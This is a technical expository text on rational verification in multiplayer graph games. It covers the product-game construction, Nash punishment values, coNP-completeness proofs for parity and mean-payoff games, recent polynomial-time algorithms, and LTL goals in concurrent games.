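Players have a real choice at only three vertices. Every play passes through (a, q₀, q₁) on its second step, and there the owner of a can move to (b, q₁). The token then alternates between (b, q₁) and (b, q₁, q₁) forever, which gives the owner of a a payoff of 1. No play gives this player more, so every Nash equilibrium gives them exactly 1. Only plays that end on b give this player 1, and they also give Leader 1.

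Demon's only real choice, at (b, q₀, q₀), affects which equilibria exist but not Leader's payoff. If Demon plans to stay on b, the owner of a may wait for one turn and then move to b. If Demon plans to move to c, the owner of a has to leave after an odd number of turns on a. Leader gets 1 in both cases, so the answer to the universal threshold problem is yes for every t below 1, as the direct argument also showed for this protocol.

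### Why the translation is correct

The theorem behind the product game is that Leader gets more than t in every Leader-fixed equilibrium whose Leader strategy fits the machine if and only if Leader gets more than t in every equilibrium of the product game. The proof turns each equilibrium of either kind into one of the other kind with the same payoffs. It is easiest to follow starting with Nash equilibria.

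A Nash equilibrium τ of the product game can be turned into a strategy for the original game. To find the players' next move after a history h of the original game, we replay h in the product game, with Demon choosing states as τ prescribes. This produces a single sequence of machine states, and so a single history of the product game. The players' next move is the one that τ makes there. If Leader has already departed from the resulting strategy, the product game may contain no matching history, and the players can then continue in any way that the machine permits.

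Let σ be the resulting profile. Leader's strategy in σ fits the machine because Demon can only follow the machine's transitions. If a player i other than Leader had a profitable deviation from σ, player i could make the same moves in the product game. Demon and the others would respond in the same way and the payoffs would be the same, so player i would also have a profitable deviation from τ. This is impossible because τ is an equilibrium, so σ is a Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium.

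Players of the product game can see the machine's state, which they cannot see in the original game. This gives them no advantage, because the history determines the state once Demon's strategy is fixed.

In the other direction, start with a Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium σ in which Leader's strategy fits the machine. By the definition of fitting, there is a state for every history such that the machine can pass from each state to the next and output Leader's moves. Let Demon choose exactly these states and moves, and let the other players move as in σ. It remains to check that nobody has a profitable deviation:

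- A player other than Leader and Demon who could gain in the product game could gain by the same moves in the original game, which is impossible because σ is a Leader-fixed equilibrium.
- Leader owns no vertex and so cannot deviate.
- Demon can deviate, but gets 0 on every play and so cannot gain.

Demon's constant payoff matters only in this last step. Suppose Demon received Leader's payoff instead, and take the one-state machine that always allows both moves from b. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, Demon would stay on b, the owner of a would move to b, and Leader would get 1. The product game would accept the protocol, even though the protocol permits a program that always moves to c and leaves Leader with 0. A constant payoff makes Demon indifferent between the allowed moves, so the equilibria also cover programs that are bad for Leader.

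### The extra step for subgame perfection

For subgame-perfect equilibria, the same argument for passing from the product game to the original game applies after every history compatible with Leader's strategy. Each such history corresponds to one in the product game along which Demon has followed τ, and τ is still an equilibrium after that history.

The opposite direction needs more care, because a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the product game must remain an equilibrium even after Demon has departed from the plan and run the machine differently. The profile σ may not give the other players sensible moves then, since a Leader-fixed equilibrium only has to be stable along histories that Leader's strategy can produce. Brice and colleagues check the new profile as if Demon had followed the plan, so they leave out the histories in which Demon departs from it.

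One can fill the gap by changing the profile so that, once Demon first departs, all players follow some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the rest of the product game. This does not affect the earlier part of the argument, because no other player can make Demon depart. It does require such an equilibrium to exist, which is guaranteed with parity, quantitative reachability, energy and discounted-sum payoffs but not with mean payoffs.

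### Which kinds of payoff the construction preserves

The universal threshold problem is different for each kind of payoff, and an algorithm for parity games works only on parity games. The translation is therefore useful only if the product of a parity game and a machine is again a parity game, and likewise for the other payoffs. This needs proof, because the product game takes two steps for every original move.

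- Parity: give (u, p) and (u, p, q) the colour of u. The same colours then recur for ever.
- Energy: put reward 0 on the first step and the original reward on the second. The running total passes through the same values.
- Mean payoff: put reward 0 on the first step and twice the original reward on the second. Twice the total over twice as many steps gives the same long-run average.
- Quantitative reachability: a target that was n steps away is now 2n steps away, so the payoff falls from 1/(1 + n) to 1/(1 + 2n). The order of the payoffs does not change, so neither do the equilibria, and it is enough to replace a threshold t between 0 and 1 by t/(2 − t).

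With discounted sums, each move in the original game multiplies all later rewards by λ, so each of the two corresponding steps in the product game should multiply them by √λ. But √λ may be irrational, as it is for λ = 1/2, and the definition of a discounted-sum game requires a rational factor.

For a deterministic machine this is easy to avoid, because Demon has nothing to choose and one can merge the two steps and keep λ. For a nondeterministic machine, Demon and the owner of the vertex both have to choose, and the equivalence holds as stated only if the class also admits factors such as √λ. Brice and colleagues published the corollary for discounted sums without this qualification. Their main positive result for these games, a procedure that confirms yes-answers, is unaffected, because it only compares finite sums with bounds, which a computer can also do exactly with √λ.

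### Nondeterminism under another kind of rationality

The product game makes the deterministic and nondeterministic problems equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. This equivalence depends on how one defines a rational response. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin prove that both problems are coNP-complete for quantitative reachability when the responses are Nash equilibria. When the environment is instead a single player with several targets who picks a Pareto-optimal play, the deterministic problem, verifying one program, is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that contains coNP and lies inside PSPACE. The nondeterministic problem, verifying a protocol, is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial-time translation from protocols to programs would make these two classes equal, which most complexity theorists do not expect.

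Demon does not help in the Pareto setting because whether a play is rational depends on all the other plays that Leader's strategy permits. Showing that a protocol fails therefore requires both a bad play and a strategy for Leader that rules out every play that is better for the environment. In the Nash setting, each player compares a play only with their own deviations from it, and an indifferent Demon can take over Leader's choices without changing those comparisons.

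Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin also use a product with the machine, but they let the system keep its choices and exempt it from the rationality condition. A protocol then fails if some strategy of the system has a rational response that gives the system a cost above the limit. This is cooperative synthesis with the inequality reversed, because the algorithm looks for a strategy and a response that together produce a bad result instead of a good one.

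### From all equilibria to one equilibrium

Most algorithms for equilibria solve existential problems, in particular the constrained existence problem. Given a game and an interval [xᵢ, yᵢ] with rational or infinite endpoints for each player i, the task is to decide whether some equilibrium gives every player a payoff inside their interval.

The answer to the universal threshold problem is no exactly when some equilibrium gives player i a payoff of t or less. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is the constrained existence problem with yᵢ = t and every other bound infinite, so the universal threshold problem is the complement of a special case of constrained existence. A-Nash is related to E-Nash in the same way.

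Algorithms for constrained existence carry over at once, with yes and no exchanged:

- If the existential problem is in NP, every yes-answer has a short proof. That proof shows that the universal answer is no, so the universal problem is in coNP.
- If the existential problem is RE, some procedure finds a suitable equilibrium whenever one exists. The same procedure confirms every no-answer to the universal problem, which is therefore co-RE. In the same way, a co-RE existential problem gives an RE universal one.
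- If the existential problem is in PSPACE, so is the universal one, because an algorithm can simply reverse its final answer.

This is why the Nash problem for energy games is RE in its existential form and co-RE in its universal form, while the reverse holds for discounted sums.

An equilibrium found in this way is also a usable counterexample. In a product game, Demon's strategy is an implementation of the protocol that fails, and the other players' strategies are a rational response that makes it fail.

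Hardness does not carry over as easily, because constrained existence might be hard only because it can impose many bounds at once, and the special case has a single upper bound. Brice therefore states the hardness results for constrained existence in a form that needs only one upper bound. Michael Ummels, who first proved them for Nash equilibria in parity games, used one lower bound.

In a parity game, adding a player can turn a lower bound on one player's payoff into an upper bound on the new player's. Suppose the bound requires player i to win. Add a player, Witness, who owns no vertex and whose colour at each vertex is player i's colour plus one. This swaps even and odd colours, so Witness wins exactly when player i loses. Witness never moves, so the equilibria stay the same, and requiring player i to get at least 1 becomes requiring Witness to get at most 0.

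The trick does not work as directly for mean payoffs. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the lower limit of the running average into the upper limit, and the two differ when the average does not converge. Brice notes that a quick change to the original hardness proof is enough.

### What the strict inequality does

The universal threshold problem requires every equilibrium to have a payoff greater than t, so its complement requires some equilibrium to have a payoff of at most t. Constrained existence can express this condition because its intervals are closed. If the universal problem instead required a payoff of at least t, its complement would require a payoff less than t, which a closed interval cannot express.

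The choice between "greater than t" and "at least t" affects the answer only if some equilibrium has a payoff of exactly t. When every payoff is 0 or 1, "greater than 0" and "at least 1" mean the same thing.

Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin require the system's cost to be at most c, which is a non-strict condition. If every edge has cost 1, this is easy to convert to a strict condition, because a target n steps away satisfies n ≤ c exactly when 1/(1 + n) > 1/(c + 2).

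No such conversion is available for discounted sums, because their payoffs can be arbitrarily close together, but the strict inequality helps. Changes far in the future barely affect a discounted sum, so if a sequence of equilibria had payoffs for player i that fell towards t, some limiting equilibrium would give player i a payoff of at most t. Therefore, if player i's payoff exceeds t in every equilibrium, it does so by at least some fixed margin. This margin allows a procedure to confirm the yes-answer after examining finitely many histories.

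### Two differences between the 2023 paper and the thesis

The 2023 paper and Brice's thesis present the same theorem and construction but differ in two details. One is the definition of a Leader-fixed subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the paper, the profile must be a Leader-fixed Nash equilibrium after every history compatible with Leader's strategy. In the thesis, it must be one after every history, although the proof still considers only the compatible ones.

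The definitions give different answers only if some subgame has no equilibrium. Let N be a mean-payoff game that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium and in which Leader owns no vertex. Brice and colleagues give an example with four vertices. We add a starting vertex owned by Leader, with one edge into N and another to a vertex x, where the token loops forever and every player gets payoff 0. With t = 0, the verdicts are as follows.

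| Leader's machine | Paper's definition | Thesis's definition | Product game |
|---|---|---|---|
| always moves to x | fails | passes | fails |
| may move to x or into N | fails | passes | passes |

Under the paper's definition, the strategy that moves to x has a rational response because the other players have nothing to decide, and Leader gets 0. Both machines permit this strategy, so both fail. Under the thesis's definition, the response would also have to be an equilibrium inside N. This is impossible, so no rational response exists and both machines pass automatically. In the product game, the verdict depends on whether Demon can enter N.

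Neither definition therefore always matches the product game. The translation is correct for Nash equilibria. It is also correct for subgame-perfect equilibria when the payoffs guarantee that one exists, and the two definitions then lead to the same verdicts. For subgame-perfect equilibria with mean payoffs, it is correct under the paper's definition if the machine is deterministic. Protocols in mean-payoff games remain a problem. Brice and colleagues propose a different form of verification for games without equilibria.

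The other difference concerns the target discounted-sum problem (TDS). Given rational numbers λ, a, b and t, with λ between 0 and 1, TDS is the problem of deciding whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. Nobody knows whether TDS is decidable. In their summary table, Brice and colleagues call rational verification with discounted sums "TDS-hard", while Brice calls it "coTDS-hard" in the thesis.

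The paper proves that TDS reduces to the complement of rational verification. Equivalently, the complement of TDS reduces to rational verification, so "coTDS-hard" is the accurate term. The distinction doesn't affect decidability, because swapping the yes and no answers of an algorithm that decides a problem gives one that decides its complement.

Whether the reduction starts from TDS or its complement matters for enumerability. TDS is co-RE because, if no sequence reaches t, a search through longer and longer prefixes eventually rules out every sequence. Rational verification with discounted sums is RE. If TDS itself could be reduced to this problem, TDS would be both RE and co-RE, and therefore decidable, which would settle the open problem.

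## Nash equilibria: punishment values and coNP-completeness

An algorithm for the universal threshold problem must look for an equilibrium that gives the chosen player a payoff of t or less. With parity and mean payoffs, one can tell from a play alone whether some Nash equilibrium produces it, so the algorithm can search for a play instead of a strategy profile. It cannot check every profile, because there are infinitely many and most have no finite description.

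### Punishment values

Suppose that player j owns a vertex v and that, once the token is on v, all the other players drop their own goals and cooperate to keep j's payoff low. The punishment value p(v) is the payoff that j can still secure:

p(v) = inf over σ₋ⱼ of sup over σⱼ of μⱼ(⟨σ₋ⱼ, σⱼ⟩),

where plays start on v. The supremum (sup) is the best payoff that j can reach, or approach, against a given strategy of the others. The infimum (inf) is the lowest level to which the others can push that payoff. Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, calls p(v) the adversarial value.

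In the three-vertex game with mean payoffs, p(c) = 0 because the token can only stay on c. The owner of b can stay there and get 1, so p(b) = 1. The owner of a can secure only 0, because the owner of b can respond to a move to b by moving to c, so p(a) = 0. By moving to c, the owner of b gives up the payoff of 1 from staying on b, but punishment values ignore the punishing players' own payoffs.

### Which plays are Nash outcomes

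Under two conditions on the payoff function, a play π is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium if and only if μⱼ(π) ≥ p(v) for every player j and every vertex v of player j that π visits.

This gives the same Nash outcomes for the three-vertex game as the direct argument did. Looping on a forever visits only a, whose owner gets 0 and can demand only 0. A play that ends on b gives both players 1, which meets every demand. A play that ends on c has passed through b, whose owner gets 0 but could have secured 1, so it is not a Nash outcome.

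To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that π visits a vertex v of player j and gives j less than p(v). By the definition of p(v), whatever the others plan to do once the token reaches v, j has a strategy from v that earns more than μⱼ(π). Player j can follow π as far as v and then switch to that strategy. So no Nash equilibrium has the outcome π.

To see why this condition is sufficient, take a play π that meets every demand and let all players follow it. If player j leaves π at a vertex v, the others switch permanently to a strategy that holds j to p(v). Player j then gets at most p(v) ≤ μⱼ(π), and so gains nothing by leaving. Everybody sees the token and knows who owns v, so the others know whom to punish.

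The proof relies on these two conditions:

- The payoffs are prefix-independent. The argument compares what j gets from v onwards with what j gets from the whole play, and these must be on the same scale.
- The infimum in the definition of p(v) is attained, so that the others have one strategy that holds j to exactly p(v).

Energy payoffs violate the first condition. Whether a player can keep their running total from going negative depends on how much they have when they arrive at a vertex, so no single number per vertex can describe what they can demand. Quantitative reachability also violates the condition, but the fix is easy, since it is enough to compare the remaining distances to the target at the vertices the play visits before j reaches it.

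A small game shows why the second condition matters. Player 1 can stay on a vertex u forever, for a payoff of 0, or move the token to a pair of vertices x and y, between which player 2 then moves it at will. If player 1 moves, their payoff is the long-run share of time that the token spends on x, or 1 if that share is 0. Player 2 can make this payoff arbitrarily small but never 0, so p(u) = 0 and staying on u meets the demand. But whatever strategy player 2 chooses, player 1 would gain by moving, so staying on u is not a Nash outcome.

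Parity and mean payoffs satisfy both conditions. In the two-player zero-sum game between j and the coalition of the others, each side has a memoryless strategy that is optimal from every vertex. Bruyère credits this result to Emerson and Jutla for parity and to Zwick and Paterson for mean payoffs. It also explains why these games always have a Nash equilibrium. If every player uses their optimal strategy against the coalition of the others, the resulting play gives each player at least p(v) at each of their vertices v that it visits, so it is a Nash outcome.

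Without such conditions, an equilibrium may not exist even for one player. In Bruyère's example, the player earns k by looping k times on a vertex before leaving it, and 0 by never leaving. No strategy is optimal, because the player can improve any plan to leave by looping once more, and can improve a plan to stay forever by leaving after at least one loop.

Bruyère attributes the theorem to Thomas Brihaye and co-authors (2013), who proved it under more general conditions. Special cases appear in earlier work by Michael Ummels with Erich Grädel and with Dominik Wojtczak. Game theorists have long used the same kind of punishment to prove the folk theorem for repeated games. Patricia Bouyer, Romain Brenguier, Nicolas Markey and Ummels extended the method to games in which players move simultaneously. In these games, the other players may not know who deviated, so they have to punish all the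 suspects at once.

The theorem lets us search for paths instead of strategies. A bad Nash equilibrium exists exactly when some path through the graph gives the chosen player t or less and gives every player at least their punishment values at the vertices it visits. Subgame-perfect equilibria require higher payoffs, which the negotiation function computes by starting from the punishment values and raising them.

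### A short proof for parity games

In a parity game with t = 0, a bad equilibrium is one in which the chosen player i loses. Since a winning player has nothing to gain by deviating, an equilibrium requires only that no losing player owns a visited vertex from which they could have won against all the others.

The following data prove that a bad equilibrium exists:

- a path without repeated vertices from v₀ to a set C of vertices, among which the token will move forever
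- for each player who loses, one memoryless strategy for the coalition of the others.

An algorithm can check the proof in polynomial time. It first checks that the token can travel from any vertex of C to any other without leaving C, so that some play visits all of C infinitely often. The smallest colours in C then determine which players win, and player i must lose.

For each losing player j, the algorithm next fixes the coalition's moves, which leaves a graph where only j has choices. It checks that j cannot get from any of their visited vertices to a cycle whose smallest colour is even. To find such cycles, it takes each even colour c in turn, deletes all vertices with smaller colours and looks for a cycle through a vertex of colour c.

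The proof is short because the path and C each contain at most |V| vertices, and a memoryless strategy specifies one edge per vertex. Every bad equilibrium also has a proof of this form. Let C be the set of vertices that the token visits infinitely often in the equilibrium's outcome, and remove all loops from the path that leads to C. The new play has the same winners and visits no new vertices, so no player gains a new profitable deviation. The memoryless coalition strategies exist by the result on zero-sum games.

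Deciding whether a bad Nash equilibrium exists is therefore in NP, so the universal threshold problem is in coNP. Ummels proved in 2008 that the existential problem for parity games is NP-complete.

### A short proof for mean-payoff games

With mean payoffs, the set C does not determine the players' payoffs, because their averages depend on how often the token uses each edge. The algorithm can work directly with these frequencies, where xₑ is the long-run share of time that the token spends on edge e. The shares are at least 0 and add up to 1, and at every vertex the incoming shares have the same sum as the outgoing ones. Player j's average reward is the sum of rⱼ(e)·xₑ over all edges e, where rⱼ(e) is j's reward on e.

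The proof of a bad equilibrium again consists of a path, a set C and a memoryless coalition strategy, this time against each player who owns a visited vertex. The checking algorithm fixes the coalition's moves against player j and computes dⱼ, the highest average reward of any cycle that j can reach from their visited vertices. This is the most that j could get by deviating. The algorithm then looks for shares on the edges inside C that satisfy two kinds of inequality:

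- Σ rⱼ(e)·xₑ ≥ dⱼ for every player j who owns a visited vertex
- Σ rᵢ(e)·xₑ ≤ t for the chosen player i.

All these conditions are linear, so linear programming can find the shares in polynomial time. The proof therefore does not have to contain them.

It remains to show that suitable shares always correspond to a play and that every bad play yields suitable shares. The first is harder than it looks. Take two vertices joined by edges in both directions, each with a loop. The loop at one vertex pays player 1 a reward of 1, the loop at the other pays player 2 a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. If both players demand 1/2, the only solution is to spend half of the time on each loop and none on the edges between them.

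No play that repeats a single cycle gives both players 1/2, because it spends a fixed share of its time crossing between the two loops. Instead, the token can stay for k turns on one loop and then k turns on the other, with k increasing by one each round. The share of time spent crossing then tends to 0, and both players get exactly 1/2. Similarly, any shares of time that satisfy the equations inside C are the limiting shares of some play. An equilibrium that realises them may need infinite memory, but the proof that it exists is short.

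For the converse, suppose a Nash outcome gives player i at most t. Its running averages may oscillate, so we choose longer and longer prefixes of the play along which player i's average converges to its lower limit. The shares of the edges in these prefixes also converge, after passing to a subsequence if necessary. The limiting shares satisfy the equations on C, give player i the same payoff as the original play, and give every other player at least their original payoff, because no subsequence of a player's averages can converge to a value below the lower limit.

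The constrained existence problem may impose upper bounds on several players. Each bound then needs its own set of shares, and the play alternates between these sets in ever longer phases, so that each player's lower limit is the smallest of that player's averages across the sets. The problem remains in NP, and Ummels and Wojtczak proved in 2011 that it is NP-complete for mean-payoff games.

### The formula game

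The proof that the universal problem is coNP-hard translates each Boolean formula into a game that has a bad equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The formula has the form C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ, where each clause Cₖ consists of literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or". The translation follows the approach of Ummels's proof, with a Witness so that one upper bound is enough.

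The game has one player for each literal, a player called Solver and a player called Witness. At each clause, Solver picks one of its literals, and the player for that literal either lets the token continue to the next clause or sends it to an exit vertex, where it stays forever. After the last clause the token returns to the first. For the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), the game looks like this:

| Vertex | Owner | Next vertex |
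|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Solver | (C₁, x) or (C₁, y) |
| (C₁, x) | player x | C₂ or exit |
| (C₁, y) | player y | C₂ or exit |
| C₂ | Solver | (C₂, ¬x) or (C₂, y) |
| (C₂, ¬x) | player ¬x | C₁ or exit |
| (C₂, y) | player y | C₁ or exit |
| exit | Solver | exit |

The players have these goals, all of which are parity conditions:

- The player for a literal loses if the token visits vertices of the opposite literal infinitely often, and wins otherwise. Vertices of the opposite literal have colour 1 and all others colour 2.
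- Witness wins if the token ends on the exit vertex, and loses otherwise. The exit vertex has colour 0 and all others colour 1.
- Solver always wins, because every vertex has colour 0.

The universal threshold problem for this game is to decide whether Witness gets more than 0 in every Nash equilibrium. Witness owns no vertex, so a bad equilibrium is any equilibrium in which the token never exits.

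Every literal player can win by moving to the exit whenever Solver picks their literal, so the punishment value of each of their vertices is 1. By the characterisation, a play that never exits is a Nash outcome exactly when every literal player whose vertex it visits wins. Solver and Witness impose no condition. If Solver makes the same two choices in every round, there are four such plays:

| Choice at C₁ | Choice at C₂ | Visited players who lose | Nash outcome? | Satisfying assignment |
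|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | ¬x | x and ¬x | no | none |
| x | y | none | yes | x true, y true |
| y | ¬x | none | yes | x false, y true |
| y | y | none | yes | y true, x either |

In the second row, players ¬x and ¬y lose, but they cannot change the outcome because the play never visits their vertices. The formula is satisfiable, so the game has bad equilibria and the answer to the universal problem is no.

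If we delete y from both clauses, the formula becomes x ∧ ¬x, which is unsatisfiable. Solver now has no choice, and a play that never exits visits x and ¬x forever. Both players lose such a play, and either could have left. The token therefore reaches the exit in every Nash equilibrium, so Witness always wins and the answer is yes.

For one direction of the general proof, suppose that an assignment satisfies the formula. Let Solver always pick the same true literal at each clause, and let the literal players always continue. The play never visits two opposite literals, so all the players it visits win. The play is a Nash outcome, and Witness gets 0.

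Conversely, suppose some Nash equilibrium gives Witness a payoff of 0. The token then passes through every clause infinitely often, so Solver picks at least one literal of each clause infinitely often. These literals include no opposite pair, because both players of such a pair would lose at vertices where they could have won. Making all of these literals true therefore gives a consistent assignment that satisfies every clause.

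The game has one vertex for each clause, one for each literal in each clause, and one exit, so constructing it takes polynomial time. An algorithm for the universal threshold problem would therefore also decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable, which is coNP-complete.

The same graph works for mean payoffs. Each literal's player gets reward −1 on every edge into a vertex of the opposite literal and 0 on all other edges. Witness gets 1 on the loop at the exit and 0 on all other edges, and Solver always gets 0. Literal players can secure 0 by exiting and can never get more, so the punishment values of the vertices they control are 0. A play that never exits is a Nash outcome exactly when every literal player whose vertex it visits gets 0.

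The proof needs one change, because Solver might pick a literal infinitely often but so rarely that its share of the time tends to 0. We set to true only the literals whose share does not tend to 0. Each clause has at least one, because the token spends a fixed share of its time at each clause's literals. If two opposite literals were both set to true, both players would get less than 0 and would have done better to exit.

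The universal threshold problem for Nash equilibria is therefore coNP-complete for both parity and mean payoffs. Brice and colleagues use the product game to conclude that the same holds for Nash rational verification, whether the machine describes a program or a protocol.

### Two-player games are now in polynomial time

Computing punishment values means solving two-player zero-sum games, and until recently nobody knew how to do this in polynomial time for parity or mean payoffs. As late as October 2026, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) called the existence of such an algorithm a major open question. The games were already known to be in both NP and coNP, which is rare for problems without a known polynomial-time algorithm.

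Parity games have had quasipolynomial algorithms since 2017 (*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, 2026). The running time of these algorithms grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The October 2026 *OpenAI Math Collection* also includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The older algorithms were only weakly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the input (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). A strongly polynomial algorithm removes this dependence.

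The new linear programming algorithm does not by itself show that parity and mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time. A known reduction expresses these games as linear programs, but with exponentially long coefficients. The algorithm solves the programs in polynomially many operations, but a computer would still need exponential time to write the coefficients down.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives the result by a different argument. Its algorithm solves mean-payoff games in which k vertices move the token at random, using N^O(2ᵏ) operations, where N is 2 plus the number of vertices and edges. The two-player games that define punishment values are the case k = 0, so solving them takes a number of operations polynomial in N. One step of the algorithm uses a search procedure by OpenAI that appears to come from the linear programming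 paper.

Lu and colleagues first solve the game with discounted sums. They keep a strategy for each player and compute what each strategy guarantees against a best reply. Every round changes some moves so that the largest gap between the two guarantees at least halves. For any rewards, the possible gaps fall into polynomially many size ranges, so the gap closes after polynomially many rounds. They then choose a discount factor so close to 1 that strategies optimal for the discounted sum are also optimal for the mean payoff.

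A standard translation reduces parity games to mean-payoff games. We renumber the colours without gaps, preserving their parity, and let D be the largest. An edge that leaves a vertex of colour c gets reward |V|^(D−c) if c is even and −|V|^(D−c) if c is odd. On a cycle without repeated vertices, the rewards for the smallest colour outweigh all the others together, so the average reward is positive exactly when that colour is even. Since memoryless strategies are optimal in both games, a player wins the parity game exactly when they can secure a positive mean payoff. The rewards have polynomially many digits, so two-player parity games are in polynomial time too.

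*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, separately from the linear programming result. The two-player games above are the special case of these games without chance.

A rational verification algorithm can now compute every punishment value at the start, so the short proof of a bad equilibrium no longer needs the coalition strategies, only the path and the set C. The linear programming step in the mean-payoff check already took polynomial time with the older algorithms.

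The universal threshold problem remains coNP-complete because the hardness proof does not depend on punishment values being hard to compute. In the formula game they are obvious because every literal player can exit. The hard part is choosing which literal players win, and n variables allow 2ⁿ consistent choices.

If the number of players is fixed, there are few enough choices to try them all, and the new algorithms make the whole problem polynomial. In a parity game, an algorithm can try every combination of smallest recurring colours, one for each player. Each combination determines which players lose. The algorithm deletes every vertex whose owner loses under that combination but could have won from that vertex, then looks for a reachable set C with the chosen smallest colours.

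In a mean-payoff game, the algorithm instead tries each possible highest demand for each player, which is either the punishment value of one of that player's vertices or no demand at all. For each combination, it deletes the vertices whose owners could demand more, then solves one linear program for each reachable part of the remaining graph in which the token can circulate. In either case, there are at most about |V|ᵏ combinations for k players, which is polynomial for fixed k. A system is therefore much easier to verify when it interacts with two or three other agents than when it interacts with many.

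## Temporal-logic goals and systems that move simultaneously

In the previous section's games, players take turns and their goals are colours or rewards. The Oxford group that made rational verification a research programme starts from models closer to what engineers write, in which all components act at the same time and each has a goal written as a temporal-logic formula.

### Goals in linear temporal logic

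Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite path. Each state on the path is labelled with basic facts, such as "the door is open". LTL combines these facts using "not", "or" and two temporal operators, X and U. Xφ means that φ holds at the next step. φUψ means that ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step before then. Two abbreviations cover most practical uses. Fφ means that φ holds now or later, and Gφ means that φ holds now and at every later step.

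Here are two example formulas, based on the case studies in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*:

- GF gossip₁. Several servers keep copies of the same data. Each of them either serves clients or exchanges updates with the others, which engineers call gossiping. The formula is true if server 1 gossips infinitely often, since at every step there must be a present or later step at which it gossips.
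- G ¬collision. Two robots start in opposite corners of a warehouse floor, and each has to reach the other's corner. The formula is true if they never occupy the same square.

The first formula is the goal of one component. The second is a property the designer cares about, but it is not part of either robot's goal, which is only F(corner).

### Simultaneous moves

The model is a concurrent game structure with finitely many players and states. In each state, every player has a set of available actions. All players choose an action at once, and their choices and the current state determine the next state. A player's payoff is 1 if the resulting path satisfies the player's goal and 0 if not. A turn-based game is the special case in which only one player has a real choice in each state.

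Simultaneous moves can leave a game without any Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players simultaneously show one side of a coin each. Player 1's goal is X match, and player 2's is X ¬match. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. An equilibrium exists if the players can choose randomly, but the strategies here are deterministic. If player 2 saw player 1's coin first, player 2 could always win, and the game would have an equilibrium, as every turn-based parity game does.

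E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether some Nash equilibrium outcome of a game satisfies an LTL formula φ, and A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether all of them do. If a game has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is yes for every φ, even a contradictory one. An analyst should therefore first check whether an equilibrium exists, a problem called Non-Emptiness.

Gao and colleagues use the coin game to reduce E-Nash to Non-Emptiness. They add two players who show coins in the first round. One wants φ to hold or the coins to match, and the other wants φ to hold or the coins to differ. If φ holds, both are satisfied whatever they show. If φ fails, one of them loses but would have won by showing the other side. The larger game therefore has a Nash equilibrium exactly when the original game has one that satisfies φ.

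### The algorithm

The algorithm in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* uses the idea behind punishment values, adapted to simultaneous moves:

1. Translate each player's goal into a deterministic parity automaton, a finite automaton that reads the labels along a path and accepts if the smallest colour that recurs forever is even. Combine the system with all these automata. A state of the combined game records the state of the system and of every automaton, and each player's colour comes from their own automaton.
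2. For each player j, compute the punishment region, the set of states from which the other players can together prevent j from reaching their goal. This is a two-player parity game in which, at each step, the coalition chooses its actions first and j replies.
3. Choose a set W of players who will reach their goals. Delete every state that lies outside the punishment region of some player not in W. Also delete every joint action at which such a player could escape their region by changing only their own action.
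4. Search the remaining graph for a path that satisfies the goals of all players in W and, for E-Nash, the property φ. If there is none, return to step 3 with another W.

As in turn-based games, the paths that pass this search are exactly the equilibrium outcomes in which the players in W win, because if a losing player leaves such a path, the others can punish that player.

In step 2 the coalition moves first because an equilibrium fixes the punishing strategies in advance. A player who considers deviating can therefore take the coalition's next actions as given, even though everyone acts at once. In the coin game, player 1 can match whatever player 2 plans to show, and player 2 can avoid matching whatever player 1 plans, so the starting state is in neither punishment region. Both players would have to win in any equilibrium, which is impossible, so the algorithm reports that there is none.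 The order matters if, for example, player 1 first chooses whether to enter the coin game and loses by staying out. If the coalition moved second, the algorithm would treat the coin game as a punishment and accept the path on which player 1 stays out. That path is not an equilibrium outcome, because player 1 could enter and match the coin that player 2 plans to show.

Step 4 has to find a path that satisfies several parity conditions at once. Together they form a Streett condition, a list of requirements of the form "if the path visits E infinitely often, it also visits C infinitely often". A standard algorithm finds such a path in polynomial time. Running the same algorithm on ¬φ and reversing the answer solves A-Nash.

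### Why the cost is doubly exponential

All three problems are complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the input size and p is a polynomial. Both exponentials come from step 1.

The first exponential comes from translating a formula into an automaton. As it reads a path, the automaton has to track which parts of the formula must still come true, and a formula of length m has up to about 2^m combinations of parts. This automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that it may guess how the path will continue. Players cannot base a punishment on a guess about future moves, so the game needs a deterministic automaton. Removing the guesses adds the second exponential and gives about 2^(2^m) states, with about 2^m colours.

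The rest of the algorithm is faster, taking time polynomial in the number of states of the original system and exponential in the number of players, since there are 2ⁿ possible sets W for n players. A faster way to solve the two-player parity games in step 2 would leave the total running time doubly exponential, because the combined game is itself doubly exponential in size.

No method can avoid doubly exponential time in general. In a turn-based game where the system's goal is φ and its environment's goal is ¬φ, one of the two has a winning strategy and therefore wins in every Nash equilibrium. Solving E-Nash thus determines whether the system can enforce φ against a hostile environment. This is the classical LTL synthesis problem, which is 2EXPTIME-complete and so provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

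Checking whether an LTL formula holds on all paths of a system, without considering equilibria, is only PSPACE-complete, so assuming that agents are rational makes verification much harder. If players can see only part of the state, the equilibrium problems are undecidable for three or more players.

### Cheaper goals

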